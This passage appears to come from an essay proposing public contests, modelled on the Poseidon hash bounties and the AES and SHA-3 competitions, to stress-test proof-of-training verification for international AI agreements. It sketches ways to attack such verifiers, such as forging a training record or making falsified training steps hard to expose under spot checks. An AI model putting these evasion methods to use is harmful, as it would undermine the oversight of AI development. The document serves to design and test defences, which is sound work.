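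The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, offered money to draw cryptanalysts' attention to Poseidon, a hash function published in 2019. Describing one step of SHA-256 to a typical zero-knowledge proof system can take tens of thousands of equations, while Poseidon needs only hundreds. But cryptanalysts had much less experience with designs like Poseidon than with designs like SHA-256.

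The Ethereum Foundation's *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* offered $200,000 in 2021 and 2022 for attacks on several such functions, and winners had to publish their method and code. A larger programme followed in November 2024, with a fund of $500,000, according to IACR (2024), the cryptologists' professional association. Khovratovich (2026) reported in *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* that the budget had passed $1.5 million by May 2026. Khovratovich helped design Poseidon and helps run the programme, but Poseidon's designers take no part in decisions about bounties and grants, and the Ethereum Foundation bars them from applying for its grants.

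The 2025 bounties were for finding inputs that make part of the output zero in versions with fewer cipher rounds. Researchers claimed ten prizes worth $69,000, the first within weeks, and left three harder ones worth $40,000 unclaimed. Zhao and Ding (2025) used a nineteenth-century method for finding the roots of polynomials in *Breaking Poseidon Challenges with Graeffe Transforms*. Jintai Ding had earlier helped break the signature scheme LUOV, so the programme attracted experienced attackers.

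The most important attack came in a research paper instead of a bounty claim. In February 2026, two researchers at ETH Zurich found that an attacker could skip several cipher rounds of Poseidon2, the faster successor to Poseidon. They did not break the recommended version, but they reduced its safety margin enough that the programme went back to the original Poseidon.

The Foundation also offered $992,000 for collisions in the full function, which outputs a list of numbers, each about 31 bits long. Two inputs whose outputs agreed in three of these numbers would earn $32,000, and the prize doubled with each further number, up to $512,000 for seven. Somebody claimed the $32,000 prize in April 2026. This does not necessarily show a weakness, because a generic search for agreement in 93 bits takes only about 2^46.5 operations. Each further number makes that search about 46,000 times as long,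 so only someone who found a real flaw would win the higher prizes.

On 31 July 2026 the programme received a collision for all 28 cipher rounds. In *Midpoint Reset*, Jo (2026) produced it by waiting until Poseidon's other constants were fixed, then choosing the matrix that mixes the function's internal state. The matrix passed the prescribed checks, but real systems do not let an attacker choose it. A prize therefore needs rules that specify who chooses each constant.

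The Foundation paused the collision prize the next day and announced on 13 August that it would drop Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's core. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) attributes this to faster proof systems, not to any attack. One prototype can prove 42,100 SHA-256 steps a second on a single laptop core, so Ethereum no longer needs a special hash function. Ivezic adds that nobody had broken the recommended versions of Poseidon, but that estimates of the work an attack would take never settled. The programme produced good attacks within two years, but it did not make people as confident in Poseidon as they are in SHA-2.

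### Prizes that a computer can judge

Six papers on the proximity-gap conjectures appeared within a week around the time the Foundation announced its $1 million prize for settling them, according to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*. The prize may have sped up some of the papers, but researchers had probably started most of the work before the announcement.

In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation turned a problem from *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) into a contest for AI agents. Entrants try to prove a higher security level for a fixed set of parameters (Ethereum Foundation, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, 2026). One program checks that they have proved exactly the stated theorem, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. The contest also publishes notes on failed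 approaches, which academic journals rarely do.

Prestige can attract researchers as well as money can. RSA Laboratories offered prizes for factoring a list of numbers until 2007, and researchers were still factoring numbers from the list in 2020.

Organisers can now also pay for attacks by AI systems. Anthropic put the cost of each of its two main results of July 2026 at about $100,000. The average cost per success is probably higher once failed attempts are included. Anthropic's model improved attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. Checking an attack on a training protocol would take less work than checking the AES result did, because the organisers could run the verifier on the forged record.

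### What studies of AI agreements propose

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes first, then "world-class red teaming", and only then manufacturing and adoption. Red teaming means paying people to attack a system before an enemy does. Their examples of it are an international NIST competition and attacks by intelligence agencies, but they do not propose rules for either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already suggested red-teaming exercises, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposed a dedicated verification project at a US national laboratory.

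*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) still expected a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and classed proof-of-training as still in research and development.

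### A winning condition

The obvious way to win such a contest is to make the reference verifier accept a false claim. But somebody then has to establish that the claim is false. None of these studies explains how, but for small models the organisers could arrange it in advance:

1. They publish a dataset, a training program and all its settings, and let entrants choose only a 32-bit seed.
2. They then draw a random 128-bit string and publish it.
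3. An attacker submits a model that recites the string in response to a fixed prompt, along with a record claiming that the model came from the published data and program. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the record.

Honest training cannot teach a model a string that did not exist when the organisers fixed the data. If each seed leads to one model, the chance that any of them recites the string by luck is at most

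2^32 / 2^128 = 2^−96.

Rounding differences between GPUs increase the number of possible models, but an attacker who could use them to teach a model the string would have found a real weakness. A computer can check the whole result, so rival states would not have to trust a jury. They could draw the string jointly, with each state first committing to its own random number.

This condition tests only for undeclared data. Testing a claim about total computation would require a different condition, and if a protocol is meant only to make cheating require a lot of computation, the rules would need to limit how much computation attackers can use. The verifier must also accept honest runs on several types of GPU, because otherwise it could avoid defeat by rejecting every run. Another prize could go to anyone who extracts a secret string from the published proof of an honest run, which would test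 whether the protocol protects private data.

Protocols based on spot checks also need weakened versions for attackers to try first, like the shortened ciphers that cryptanalysts start with. If 1% of the training steps are false, 299 checks have a 95% chance of catching the cheat, but only if repeating a false step always exposes it. If repeating a false step exposes it only one time in 20, the chance falls to 14%, so attackers should concentrate on making false steps hard to expose. Organisers could start with a verifier that tolerates large rounding differences and make it stricter as attackers succeed. The attackers' progress would show how close they are to defeating the full version.

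### The rest of the rules

Most of the other rules can come from earlier contests.

| Part | Possible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge instances | Models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters | Sizes that designers have already tested |
| Published transcripts | Honest records, successful forgeries and notes on failed attacks | Ethereum Foundation's contest for AI agents |
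| Elimination | Two or three competition rounds, with tweaks between them | AES and SHA-3 |
| Software | Bugs in the verifier count, but separately from design flaws | Inference from bugs in SHA-3 and SNARK code |
| Paid attacks | Research grants, bounties and an AI-run attack on each entry | Poseidon programme, with the AI attacks added by inference |
| Organisers | Institutions from two rival states and a neutral one | Inference from disputes at ISO |

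Small instances would keep the contest open to universities. A training run like the one Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2 would take a few hours on one modern AI chip. If an AI-run attack cost $100,000 per entry, attacking ten entries would cost $1 million per round. For comparison, Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices for AI chips.

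Including the software would complicate the contest, because a missing constraint in the code could eliminate an entry whose design was sound. The organisers could let the team fix the code and stay in, as long as the bug remained on its record. Leaving the software out would be worse, because a cheating company would attack the verifier's code.

### Small models, secret attacks and limited time

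A protocol that withstands attack on small models may still fail on large ones. Frontier training uses many machines, low-precision numbers and a lot of reinforcement learning, which existing tests mostly leave out. Results about commitments should carry over from small models because commitments work the same way at any size, but results about rounding tolerances and memorisation tests may not. Testing those on large models would require AI companies to supply records from large runs, perhaps through the pilot programmes that Baker and colleagues want. Even then, forging a record of a frontier run may cost more than any contest could pay, so the records would solve only part of the problem.

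States may keep their best attacks secret, and a competition cannot force them to publish. Verifiers can limit the damage by using checks that do not depend on cryptography. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including sensors that measure a data centre's power use, interviews with staff, and protection for whistleblowers. If 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If only ten people know, it is about 10%. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its 2023 model GPT-4, but whistleblowing will become less reliable if AI systems take over more of the work. Proofs about declared training runs would also not cover limits on research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms for checking those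 limits.

Publishing attacks could also help cheaters. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details of a verification system public and keeping others confidential. During a competition, publishing attacks does little harm because no agreement depends on the entries yet. Afterwards, researchers could report attacks privately to the verifiers before publishing them. Verifiers can also make their method public but keep secret which training steps and test questions they choose.

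The most serious objection is that a public contest could take too long. NIST took three years from the formal call to choose a winner for AES and five for SHA-3. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival states that pause frontier AI development while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that secretly resumed work could catch up, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In the paper's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that a contest as long as the one for AES would finish too late if it started with the pause.

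The competition would therefore have to start before anyone signs an agreement. In the scenario Gan models, the United States and China agree in 2029 and pause in 2035, which would leave enough time. If a crisis forces an earlier agreement, the parties could use SHA-256 for commitments without waiting for a contest, and Ethereum's change of plan suggests that proof systems can increasingly use standard hash functions too. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. Harack also considers confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except while processing it, good enough to start checking commercial models. Confidential computing was not designed to resist a great power, so the agreement should let the parties add stronger checks once those checks have survived public attack.
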